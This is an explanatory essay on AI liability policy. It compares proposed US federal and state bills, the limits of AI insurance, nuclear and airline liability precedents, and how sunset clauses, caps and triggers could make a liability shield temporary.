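Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a different bill, which would give AI developers a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The federal government could block some models, and a company that objected would have to go to court, the reverse of Anthropic's plan. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September,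 and the bill's effect on victims depends on details that Reuters' sources did not settle. A federal duty of care could help plaintiffs if they can sue over a breach, but it could leave them worse off if only the government can enforce it and it replaces state duties.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft from March, the Trump America AI Act, would override some conflicting state laws but make it easier to sue AI developers. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), it would let people sue developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty over harms that include financial loss and psychological anguish. It would preserve general state laws, including common law, and repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. Blackburn had not formally introduced the bill when the law firm wrote its summary.

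### Reporting incidents to the White House

In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials formed the month before to deal with advanced AI, told developers to report incidents and repair any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate delay or a "failure to take responsibility". *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on the news page of the software company Emergent, reports that a month later the group urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that voluntarily report serious incidents. The limit would last 12 months and could be extended.

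The White House's recommendation would protect companies only from federal agencies, and only to the extent that each agency follows it. It can't cancel a victim's claim under state law. Companies may therefore still hesitate to report, because a report that became public could help people sue them. Congress could address this by barring the use of reports as evidence, but that would give companies real, though limited, protection from victims' lawsuits.

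### Proposals to make suing easier

In September 2025, Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified at a Senate hearing chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. About two weeks later, Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and selling an unreasonably dangerous or defective product. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq argues that treating AI as a product would also rule out a Section 230 defense.

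Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue in federal court, and a claimant would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause. Contracts could not waive these rights or unreasonably limit liability. States could pass stronger protections. The law would also apply to harm that happened before Congress passed it, if the suit was filed afterward.

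The bill partly addresses the problem of defendants who can't pay. A deployer, meaning a company that uses or operates the AI system, would normally be liable only if it had substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it. But if the developer was insolvent or out of the court's reach, the victim could collect from the deployer, which could then try to recover the money from the developer. This helps the victim at the expense of a deployer that may have done nothing wrong and would recover little from a bankrupt developer.

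The Senate Judiciary Committee lists the American Association for Justice, the main trial lawyers' group, among the AI LEAD Act's supporters, along with Encode and the children's advocacy group Fairplay for Kids. Trial lawyers would gain business from the bill, as they would from the proposed changes to vaccine compensation. Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* argues that victims currently have no clear path to hold a company accountable. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The bill's drafting is less hostile to business than that suggests, though, as the law firm Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of it to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group whose members include companies.

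Two proposals from the fall of 2026 deal with agents. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' ability to hack. Hawley's call for new regulation put him at odds with the White House and much of his party (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Bessent also wants developers to be liable, but he thinks existing law is enough.

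Trahan released the other proposal, a draft called the CLAIM Act, on October 7. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. If an agent broke into a hospital's computers despite careful testing, the hospital would normally lose a negligence suit, but it could win under this rule. Trahan also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, so she would relieve developers of some state regulation while increasing their liability to victims.

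The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for roughly the same disasters for which SB 3444 would shield them. A victim would not have to prove negligence or a defect. The bill would apply after 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, counted for one event or over twelve months. The institute compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, for which courts have long imposed strict liability.

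The proposal would cover only developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They could not avoid liability by arguing that the model acted on its own or by using a contract to make a customer pay. Universities, end users and businesses that merely use the models would be exempt. A company that released a model for anyone to download would remain strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering their injury and would keep any claims under other laws.

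Strict liability makes the developer responsible for damages but does not ensure that it can pay them. The institute's summary mentions no insurance requirement, so victims would still not be fully compensated if a disaster cost more than the developer was worth.

### Where the proposals stand

None of the federal bills below had become law by early December 2026. Those formally introduced will expire when this Congress ends in January, unless it passes them first. Lummis and Durbin are both leaving the Senate then, so the RISE Act will need a new lead sponsor, and the AI LEAD Act will need either a new one or Hawley to lead it alone.

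| Proposal | Effect on victims' lawsuits | Protection from regulators | Built-in end | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Bars most suits over errors in professional use, if the developer discloses enough | None | None | Introduced June 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Bars suits over catastrophes unless the developer was reckless or acted intentionally | None in the synopsis | Ends if overlapping federal rules arrive | Sent to committee February 2026 |
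| California SB 813 | Gives developers of certified models a defense | None | Three-year licenses for certifiers | Stalled in committee May 2025 |
| Ball's draft statute | Leaves them in place | Blocks four kinds of new state AI law | Three years | Published 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Grants no general immunity | Overrides state frontier AI laws | Three years in the June draft | Introduced July 2026 |
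| Anthropic draft | Leaves common law claims in place | Overrides some state laws and makes models hard to block | None reported | Under revision since October 2026 |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Depends on who can enforce the duty of care | Overrides state AI laws | Not published | No text by mid-September 2026 |
| Trump America AI Act | Makes suing easier | Overrides some conflicting state laws | None reported | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
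| White House advice on incidents | None | Asks agencies to go easier on companies that report | 12 months, possibly longer | Issued November 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Treats AI as a product and makes suing easier | None | None | Introduced September 2025 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Adds liability for hacking by agents | None | None reported | Introduced fall 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Makes developers liable even if they took care | None | None reported | Draft, October 2026 |
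| Future of Life Institute model bill | Makes developers strictly liable for catastrophes | None | None for the law itself | Model text, July 2026 |

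## Does the case for shielding a young industry fit AI?

Legislatures usually shielded earlier industries because investors or insurers stayed away, because the public stood to gain more than companies could charge for, or because one accident could ruin any company. It also mattered whether the victims had agreed to the risk. Some of these considerations apply to AI developers in 2026 and others plainly don't, and which ones apply often differs between a start-up and Alphabet.

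### Are developers short of capital?

The largest AI companies could probably pay a very large claim. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considered which AI companies could pay $20 billion, roughly the most a company can insure on the commercial market. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He was less sure about OpenAI, which had reportedly lost $5 billion in 2024, and Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $60 billion.

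Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The infant-industry argument is meant for industries that investors avoid, but investors paid that price for Anthropic even though no law caps what the company could owe after an accident.

Other developers are much smaller. In mid-2025, the French company Mistral had annual revenue of about $30 million and Canada's Cohere about $100 million. Trout expected a $20 billion claim to bankrupt start-ups like these. But a liability cap would do little for companies with so few assets, as Shavell's model predicts.

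Mistral also releases open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A developer that gives its model away may earn nothing from most of its users, so it has less income to pay for accidents. But open-weight developers are not always small, since Meta has released models this way too.

### Can they buy insurance?

Developers can buy some insurance, but far too little to cover a catastrophe. Most coverage for AI accidents still comes from policies that don't mention AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that as of March 2026, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in this "silent coverage", which insurers had neither priced nor excluded.

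Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard AI exclusions from the Insurance Services Office, which writes model policy language for American insurers. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (a category that includes libel) when generative AI causes them. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes injury and damage from a company's products or finished work. By mid-2026, state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of the AI exclusions that insurers had filed, according to Trout and colleagues.

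The result is confusing for buyers. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market with no clear standard. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most policyholders had not checked what coverage they still had.

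A few insurers now sell policies specifically for AI, which cover losses from problems such as invented facts, data leaks and copyright violations. The largest policies have limits of $50 million. Nuclear insurers offered more than that in 1957, even without adjusting for inflation, and Congress still considered it too little.

Larger policies would be expensive. After talking to insurers, Trout estimated that a few insurers might cover AI catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, for 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit. At that rate, $300 million of coverage would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, compared with $150,000 to $1.5 million for an ordinary cyber policy of the same size. Alphabet could easily pay $30 million, but that was Mistral's entire annual revenue in mid-2025. Trout expected insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million.

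They are cautious partly because three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business use. Insurers normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times, but a fault in one popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues still think coverage in the billions is possible by 2030 if insurers share data and test systems themselves. Several of these colleagues work for insurers, and Trout works for a start-up that sells AI insurance, so they would benefit from such a market.

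The shortage of liability insurance is real, but it supports a shield only for developers that can't bear the risk themselves. Small developers have more reason to complain, because business customers often won't buy from a company without liability insurance.

### Does the public gain much that developers cannot charge for?

The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could raise American GDP by up to 5.4 percent over ten years, but developers and the businesses that pay them would keep much of that gain. Public help makes sense only for benefits that developers aren't paid for and wouldn't otherwise provide.

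Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, doubts that AI clearly produces public goods the way vaccination does. A vaccine protects people besides the one who receives it, whereas a company that subscribes to a coding assistant gets most of the benefit itself. The argument is stronger for open-weight models, since people use them for free.

Safety research is probably the clearest example of a benefit that AI developers provide to others without being paid for it. If one developer finds a better way to control its models, rivals can often copy the method, so each has reason to spend less on the research than it is worth to all of them. Trout sees this as a serious market failure. This copying closely resembles the way firms learn from each other in Melitz's model of infant industries. But a cap on damages helps a careless developer as much as one that publishes its safety research,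 while a grant could pay for the research directly.

### Are the victims customers or strangers?

AI's victims include both users and people who never dealt with the developer. Many of the best-known lawsuits involve people who used a chatbot and had accepted its terms, although some were children. The second group includes an Australian mayor who, Tran writes, considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal.

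AI agents put more strangers at risk, because they can move money or change software on one person's instructions and harm someone else. Trout and colleagues expect claims for physical injury to grow as companies put agents into vehicles, buildings and factories. In a large cyberattack or an epidemic that AI helped cause, nearly all the victims would be strangers.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, would rely more on contracts. In early 2025, he imagined in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that AI systems would negotiate terms for each business use of an agent. A developer might promise to cover millions of dollars of a florist's losses but offer a hospital much less, because the hospital's use is riskier. Developers that took part would get a shield from tort suits. Ball suggested that the contracts could also provide compensation for bystanders.

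A reader replied below the essay that a bystander has no contract with the developer and no duty to sign one. The terms bystanders would accept also depend on what they could win in court without a contract. The reader has the stronger argument. Two companies can divide their own risks as they like, but they have little reason to be generous to someone outside the contract unless the law already gives that person a claim.

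### Could one accident exceed any firm's ability to pay?

It could, though nobody knows how likely that is. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, but not much more. Some experts fear that AI could help someone start a pandemic, and Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion for the United States alone. Anthropic's market value in November would have covered less than a fifth of that sum, and its shares would probably collapse if its model were to blame.

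The evidence from 2026 is about what models can do. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The head of the National Security Agency told senators that in a demonstration it had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used it to fix 423 security flaws in one month. The same ability could cause or prevent enormous damage, so these results are little help in estimating how often accidents will happen.

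Bankruptcy already caps what a company can be made to pay, so the risk of an accident large enough to bankrupt it is a better argument for ensuring there is money to pay victims than for limiting liability.

### What a jury might get wrong

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, Ball argues that American courts let juries overrule experts. His main example is Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper who developed cancer after a broken hose soaked him in the weedkiller Roundup. The Environmental Protection Agency considered the product unlikely to cause cancer, but a San Francisco jury awarded Johnson $289 million, which appeals reduced to $21 million. Another 154,000 lawsuits followed, and the manufacturer has paid more than $10 billion.

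Ball also blames the expansion of liability in the mid-twentieth century for driving vaccine makers out of business and making insurance unaffordable for day-care centers and towns. Research on vaccines supports his claims about supply and prices. He cites no study that separates liability from other causes for many of the other effects, and he concedes that it is impossible to say how many lives the liability system saved. He also had to correct his account of the law, because courts have increasingly judged product designs by a standard closer to negligence since 1998.

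AI could make the jury problem worse, because by the time a case reaches trial the model may be several generations old, and jurors may judge it by precautions developers discovered later. Good written standards would help. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that American courts can already use voluntary safety standards to decide what reasonable care requires. But following common practice does not always count as reasonable care. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat owner liable for not having a working radio, although most tugboats had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

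But standards also go out of date. Trout and colleagues compared four standards that companies use for AI and found that one, ISO 42001, did not mention AI systems inventing facts. Its publisher probably revises it about every five years, while the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months.

Developers also object that they can't prevent every misuse. They are right that someone determined to commit a crime may get around good safeguards, and that a developer can't recall an open-weight model people have already downloaded. A rule from nuclear law could help in some of these cases. As Kierans and colleagues explain, a reactor's operator can be liable for harm caused by outsiders if its security was inadequate. A similar rule would let people sue an AI developer for careless safeguards without making it pay for every crime committed with its model.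 For an open-weight model, courts would often have to decide whether the developer should have released it at all.

Another worry is that legal costs would ruin small developers, just as defenders of Section 230 fear they would ruin small websites. But Ball himself complains that lawyers pursue the richest plausible defendant, which should direct many suits away from start-ups. Congress could exempt small developers, but a small company's model can cause as much harm as a large company's.

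### What a shield might make permanent

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made the opposite case to a Senate committee in March 2026. In *Learning From Section 230*, he argued that Congress should not grant broad immunity to an industry whose future it can't predict. He said the first law to decide who governs an industry "often becomes the last major law". Once courts stop hearing cases, he argued, they never develop rules for the harms that occur, and the industry grows powerful enough to block a new law.

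The history of Section 230 largely supports him, although Congress narrowed it in 2018 and some courts have narrowed it since. His warning is strongest for immunity without an expiry date. He also treats proposals to override state AI laws as immunity from lawsuits, but only some of them would grant it.

Carson offered Congress other choices, including safety standards that agencies could update, legal protection for companies that pass outside reviews, and compulsory insurance with requirements that rise with a system's abilities. So he does not oppose every safe harbor. Ball would accept one for developers that meet industry standards, and would let a company ignore those standards if it was willing to face lawsuits. The two disagree mostly about whether developers should have protection before anyone has tested the standards.

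Trout and colleagues report that the law professor Gabriel Weil would increase liability through larger punitive damages after near misses, because a catastrophe could bankrupt the developer before victims collected much. Suppose an accident does $10 million of damage but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss from that disaster was $1 billion, so a court could add that amount to the damages. The developer would then have a reason to prevent disasters too large for it to pay for. But the court would have to estimate the chance of disaster, and experts' estimates might differ a hundredfold.

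Ball doubts that liability does much to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme losses. Trout partly agrees. He suspects that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash to cover accidents, because both believe they are in a race of historic importance.

If they are right, a shield against catastrophic claims would reduce safety by less than a simple calculation implies. But it would still leave victims unpaid and give the developer even less reason to take care. Trout also points out that customers already punish frequent, visible failures, such as a chatbot that invents refund policies, while rare disasters bring little pressure from the market. By that reasoning, Illinois' SB 3444 would remove liability where it is most needed, since the bill applies only to disasters.

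### Borrowing from nuclear power

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a middle course. The developer of a frontier model would be strictly liable for any event that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and victims could claim only against the developer. The law would cap the developer's liability and require the developer to carry insurance.

He argued that the cap would not make developers careless if it was well above what they could otherwise pay, and that raising it much beyond $200 billion would mostly make them do less business. The cap may no longer be well above what developers could pay. At $200 billion, it would be far below Anthropic's market value, so it would give the company's shareholders real protection.

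By 2025, Trout had worked out the insurance in more detail. Each of the few frontier developers would carry at least $2 billion in coverage for specific disasters that insurers normally exclude. They could not buy it from a subsidiary, because that would be insuring themselves. Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that the developers own together, so that each would lose money if another was careless. If the developers refused to form one, the government could threaten to make private insurers form a pool, which would probably charge more.

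Trout's model is the American nuclear industry, where plant owners can buy insurance from their mutual only if they join an institute that inspects their plants. The institute once helped get a company's chief executive fired after the company ignored its warnings. But the owners created the mutual and the institute only after the accident at Three Mile Island, which happened even though the plant already had liability insurance. Trout admits that skeptics have a point here. The institute also had the backing of a strong federal regulator, and AI developers do not yet face one.

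Trout and colleagues add government money for losses beyond the industry's share. They say the Price-Anderson Act works this way, although large reactors no longer have such a guarantee.

Unlike plain immunity, this scheme would pay victims without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. Suppose five developers each carry $2 billion of insurance and promise up to $10 billion more to a shared pool. If one developer's model causes $30 billion of harm, that developer's insurer pays $2 billion and the five companies split the other $28 billion, or $5.6 billion each. Under SB 3444, the developer might owe nothing. An accident costing $100 billion would exhaust the pool, and taxpayers or victims would bear the remaining $48 billion.

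The example also shows a problem with copying the nuclear system. Owners of 95 reactors share its cost, so five AI developers would each have to promise 19 times as much as the owners promise per reactor to create a pool of the same size. The developers might also have to pay just as the accident scared off their investors.

Another problem is that an AI developer has less control over how its models are used than a power company has over its reactor, which it runs at a fixed, licensed site that inspectors can visit. Few companies develop frontier models, but thousands of businesses build products on them, and anyone can run an open-weight model. Making the developer solely liable would simplify claims, but it would also remove a careless business's reason to use the model safely.

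Reactor accidents are also much better understood than AI accidents, because reactor owners have studied how equipment might fail and how much damage would follow. AI insurers have no comparable studies, and past insurance claims may be of little use in predicting losses from a new model. Trout replies that insurers could still charge larger developers more and refuse to cover any developer that lacked basic safeguards. That might limit risky activity, but it would do less to reward a developer for being safer than its rivals.

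### The nearest precedents

| Question | Most similar case | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of capital | Airlines in the 1950s, which could sell shares easily but kept their cap | Airlines did not compete with companies that gave their product away |
| Lack of insurance | Nuclear power in 1957 | The largest AI developers can cover much of the gap themselves |
| Unpaid public benefits | Internet services that people use free of charge | Websites mostly carry other people's words, while an AI model generates its own |
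| Type of victim | Shipping, which can harm both cargo owners and people on a bridge | Cargo owners are usually businesses with insurance, while many chatbot users are individuals and some are children |
| Size of the worst accident | Nuclear power | A reactor accident starts in one place, while copies of a faulty model can fail in many countries at once |

Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear power the most direct parallel for catastrophic risk. But a national pool might not cover victims abroad. Tran also notes that countries differ in how they set compensation and how well their courts can handle such claims.

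Every earlier shield also covered a fairly narrow range of accidents, but a single AI model might libel a politician, give a patient bad medical advice and help someone break into a bank. An industry pool built for disasters would be far too elaborate for claims over a chatbot that misstates a refund policy, and an immunity designed for websites would leave the victims of a disaster with nothing.

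## Can a shield be written so that it ends?

No legislature can guarantee that a liability shield will end, because a later one can always extend it. It can only choose what happens if no new law is passed. With a sunset clause, the protected companies have to get a law passed to keep the shield, instead of their critics having to get one passed to end it. Passing a law is much harder than blocking one, so the clause can decide whether the shield lasts.

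### A chance to learn

In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) argues that Congress should normally prefer temporary laws when it responds to a newly recognized risk. Congress's first decision is likely to be wrong, and by a second vote it will know more and may be less frightened. Lobbyists also have more reason to be honest if they must return for a renewal, because legislators can punish them for misleading claims. Gersen compares this to venture capital, where investors pay a start-up in stages and can walk away. He concedes that legislators may find it harder than investors do to set milestones in advance.

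Gersen's main example only partly supports his theory. After September 11, reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from future attacks for three years. Insurers had testified that terrorism was uninsurable in a way that natural disasters were not, but they had sought similar federal help with natural disasters in three earlier Congresses. The prospect of a renewal vote had not made them candid, which Gersen calls "something of an embarrassment" for his theory. Congress did ask more of insurers in 2005, when it raised the losses needed to trigger federal help. But in 2019 it extended the program through 2027, twenty-five years after it began.

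A government learns more from a temporary law if it designs the law as an experiment. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, gives the example of letting drivers exceed the speed limit by 20 kilometers an hour on certain highways at weekends, then comparing traffic and air quality there with other roads. The authorizing law should state the experiment's aims, its duration and how officials will judge it. Governments end many experiments early or evaluate them badly, so nobody can tell whether the new rule caused the results.

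A nationwide shield for AI developers would be a poor experiment, because it would leave no similar unshielded companies for comparison. Congress could instead shield one use of AI, such as reading medical scans, in only some states. A regulatory sandbox, which relaxes rules for a small group of firms, also leaves other firms for comparison. But regulators choose the most promising applicants, so the results may not hold for the rest. Gersen notes that companies may also behave differently under a law they expect to lapse. An AI developer might be unusually careful before a renewal vote and less careful afterward.

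Catastrophes are also too rare for anyone to learn much about their risk in one term of a shield. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent a year, the chance of a decade without one is 90 percent. At 5 percent a year, it is still 60 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence about which estimate was right, although defenders of the shield would surely cite them in its favor.

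### How often do sunset clauses end anything?

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, wants Congress to prefer laws without an end date, since it can always amend or repeal them. She draws mostly on temporary tax breaks, whose deadlines keep bringing lobbyists back. When a staff member asked a congressman why these breaks weren't permanent, he replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" One lobbyist described telling clients that a permanent extension was a long shot, winning them another year, and getting rehired.

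Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, answered that this argument is compelling for taxes but Kysar applies it too broadly. They have a point, because Congress often puts an end date on a tax cut to reduce its official cost under budget rules, while a liability cap usually has little official cost to reduce. But Kysar's worry about lobbying applies well to leading AI developers, which are few and rich. Kysar herself objects less to end dates on emergency measures and experiments.

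Her figures suggest that renewal is common but not automatic. By a 2003 count, Congress had let only one of these recurring tax breaks expire in twenty-five years. But five of the twenty-one due to expire in 2008 did lapse. Gersen likewise finds that neither renewal nor expiry is the norm. Congress kept a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little effect on hiring, but let a tax break for employer-provided legal services lapse in 1992 and a ban on some assault weapons lapse in 2004.

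States have tried end dates on a larger scale. By the early 1980s, thirty-five had laws requiring periodic review of government agencies and similar bodies. The Mercatus Center (2015) describes typical terms of four to twelve years, with legislative staff or state auditors recommending whether to continue, change or end each agency. Colorado, one of the first states to adopt such a law, spent $212,000 on reviews and saved $6,810 by closing three small agencies. Most states eventually abandoned the broad versions of these laws.

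A newer study by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt is more favorable. Quandt's Archbridge Institute summary, *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, reports that adopting a sunset law was associated with a 27 percent rise in a state's economic output per person within ten years. It's hard to believe that agency reviews could do so much, and the estimate shrinks when Jones and Quandt exclude states without a good comparison. The more useful finding is that the gains tapered off after about five years. Quandt attributes this to early reviews clearing out the weakest agencies while the survivors learned how to pass. He concludes that sunset laws work only if expiry is a real possibility.

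A sunset clause can end a liability shield that nobody will fight to keep, as the Y2K Act showed, but it is much less reliable when an industry still wants the shield.

### Ways to write the ending

The simplest clause ends the shield on a fixed date. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) note that expiry can be automatic or can depend on a vote. If the shield continues unless legislators vote to end it, the clause adds little, because they could have voted to end it anyway. Automatic expiry is stronger, but companies can get around it by getting an extension attached to a bill that must pass, as happened with nuclear power in 2024. A short term produces constant lobbying and little new evidence, but companies will largely ignore a distant date.

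An expiration date at least gets a committee's attention. Gersen quotes a congressional aide who listed the expiring Price-Anderson Act among the things "that something must be done about". But in the same 1992 study, expiring laws significantly constrained 56 percent of committee chairs, so committees may review each law only hurriedly.

A legislature could instead write a trigger that ends the shield when the industry reaches a certain size or can buy enough insurance. A trigger follows the infant-industry argument more closely than a fixed date does, but somebody has to decide when it has been met. Gangur's *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* sorts such clauses by how much legal certainty they provide. The most certain depend on an official legal act, such as a published government order. Others depend on information that a public authority publishes in some other form. The least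 certain depend on private parties and may depend on information the public can't see, and it is unclear whether these are legal. A clause that relied on an insurance broker's private estimate of available coverage would be in this last group.

Companies could delay a revenue trigger by reporting AI income as advertising or cloud computing. The shield's end date would also be hard to predict. If the shield ended once industry revenue reached ten times its 2027 level, it would end in 2052 if revenue grew 10 percent a year, but in 2040 if it grew 20 percent.

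A cap with an insurance trigger, which ends the cap once enough insurance is available, could keep that insurance from being offered. Shipping caps based on available insurance can have the same problem. Developers whose liability is capped at $1 billion have no reason to buy $5 billion of coverage, so insurers may never offer it. Counting developers' own assets as well as their insurance would avoid this problem, but the largest developers might then not qualify for a cap in the first place.

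**A rising cap.** A cap can be written to rise with inflation, as airline liability limits do through the Montreal Convention's five-year reviews. It then keeps its value without another vote, but it does not end. It can still fall behind the harm it is meant to cover, for instance if medical costs rise faster than other prices or AI systems take on more dangerous work. Indexing might even help a cap survive, since the Warsaw limit became intolerable partly because inflation had made it so small.

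A cap tied to industry revenue would rise as the industry grew, and eventually it would be so high that it protected almost nobody. The risk is in how the law defines revenue. If it used each company's own revenue, a developer could keep its cap low by putting its riskiest model in a small subsidiary. Using the whole industry's revenue would soon raise the cap above anything a start-up could pay, though bankruptcy would limit the start-up's losses anyway.

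**Conditions.** A safe harbor can end for one company without ending for the others. If a developer loses protection whenever it breaks a stated safety rule, it has a continuing reason to comply. But companies may comply only on paper, and victims usually discover a breach only after an accident and must then pay lawyers to prove it. Courts may also hesitate to remove a whole shield over a small lapse, as in the dispute over the small type on Korean Air Lines' tickets. A law could avoid that problem by matching the lost protection to the harm the breach caused.

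**A duty to publish claims.** Congress could require companies to report claims and payments before any renewal vote. But a shield discourages claims. Few people sue an immune company, so its record will look good however much harm it does. Confidential settlements would hide more of that harm. The reports would therefore need to cover injuries and uncompensated losses, not just lawsuits. A no-fault compensation fund makes this easier, because people file claims with it even when they can't sue. Legislators could still ignore the figures, as the hiring credit shows.

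### A $1 billion cap from 2027 to 2057

Suppose Congress passes a law in 2027 that caps an AI developer's liability at $1 billion per accident. Prices then rise 3 percent a year, and the industry's revenue grows 10 percent a year, including inflation. In 2057, an accident causes $20 billion of harm, or about $8.2 billion in 2027 dollars. The table shows how much of that loss victims could recover under different versions of the law if the developer can pay.

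| Version of the law | Cap in 2057 | Value in 2027 money | Share of the loss that victims recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | $1 billion | $412 million | 5 percent |
| Cap indexed to inflation | $2.4 billion | $1 billion | 12 percent |
| Cap tied to industry revenue | $17.4 billion | $7.2 billion | 87 percent |
| Cap that ends when revenue has grown tenfold | None since 2052 | None | All of it |
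| Expiry clause, renewed unchanged | $1 billion | $412 million | 5 percent |
| Expiry clause, not renewed | None | None | All of it |

The fixed cap loses almost three-fifths of its value without anyone voting to cut it. The revenue-linked cap leaves victims far better off, but only because this example assumes three decades of rapid growth. If revenue grew 3 percent a year, that cap would be worth no more than the indexed one.

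An expiry clause can give victims the best or the worst result, depending on how Congress votes. If the law ran for ten years at a time and each renewal had a 90 percent chance of passing, the cap would have an 81 percent chance of surviving until 2057. With two-year terms, it would have to survive fourteen votes, and its chance would fall to 23 percent. But such frequent renewals would probably become a formality, as they nearly did for space launches, so each would be more likely to pass. Congress could also change the cap at any renewal, which is the main reason to hold renewal votes even if the shield is likely to continue.

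### Would investors still come?

The main objection to a temporary shield is that investors will discount protection that may expire, so the shield may fail to attract the money it was meant to. Kysar points out that General Electric warned its investors about a tax provision due to expire in 2008, even though Congress had extended it all four times before. She argues that such uncertainty distorts investment.

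Gersen's formula for the value of a law's benefits shows how large the discount could be. If a shield saves a company v each year and a dollar next year is worth δ dollars today, a permanent shield is worth v/(1 − δ). If v is $100 million and δ is 0.95, that is $2 billion. A shield that lasts only ten years is worth about $803 million, or 40 percent as much. But if investors think each ten-year renewal has a 90 percent chance of passing, the temporary shield is worth about $1.74 billion, or 87 percent as much as the permanent one. So when a company argues that an end date would scare off investors, it is assuming that it might really lose the shield.

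Leaving out an end date does not make protection certain, because legislatures can still repeal a shield, as New York did with its COVID-19 immunity. Ranchordás argues more broadly in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015) that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary to keep laws in step with society, which makes them more dependable in the long run. That long-run benefit may not reassure someone deciding whether to invest this year.

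A more practical answer is to keep protecting past conduct after the law expires. The first American bankruptcy law, passed in 1800 to last about five years, let cases already under way finish after it expired. A nuclear reactor keeps its liability protection for as long as it operates. An AI law could cover any model released before the end date. Investors would know the rules when they funded a model, and only models released later would face full liability.

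This would need limits, because people can keep using an open-weight model indefinitely. Developers would also have a reason to rush out an early version just before the deadline and call everything afterward an update. The law could cover only accidents within, say, five years of release and treat a major update as a new model. Most AI investors should accept these limits more easily than nuclear investors would, because developers replace their leading models quickly, while a reactor may run for decades.

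### End dates in the AI bills

The RISE Act relies on conditions instead of an end date. A developer that fails to update its documents on time can lose its immunity, but only for later harm caused by that failure. This avoids removing the whole shield over a trivial lapse, though a patient would have to prove that the lapse caused the harm. The documents describe the product and its known failures, not the claims people have brought over it, so Congress would learn little from them about uncompensated victims.

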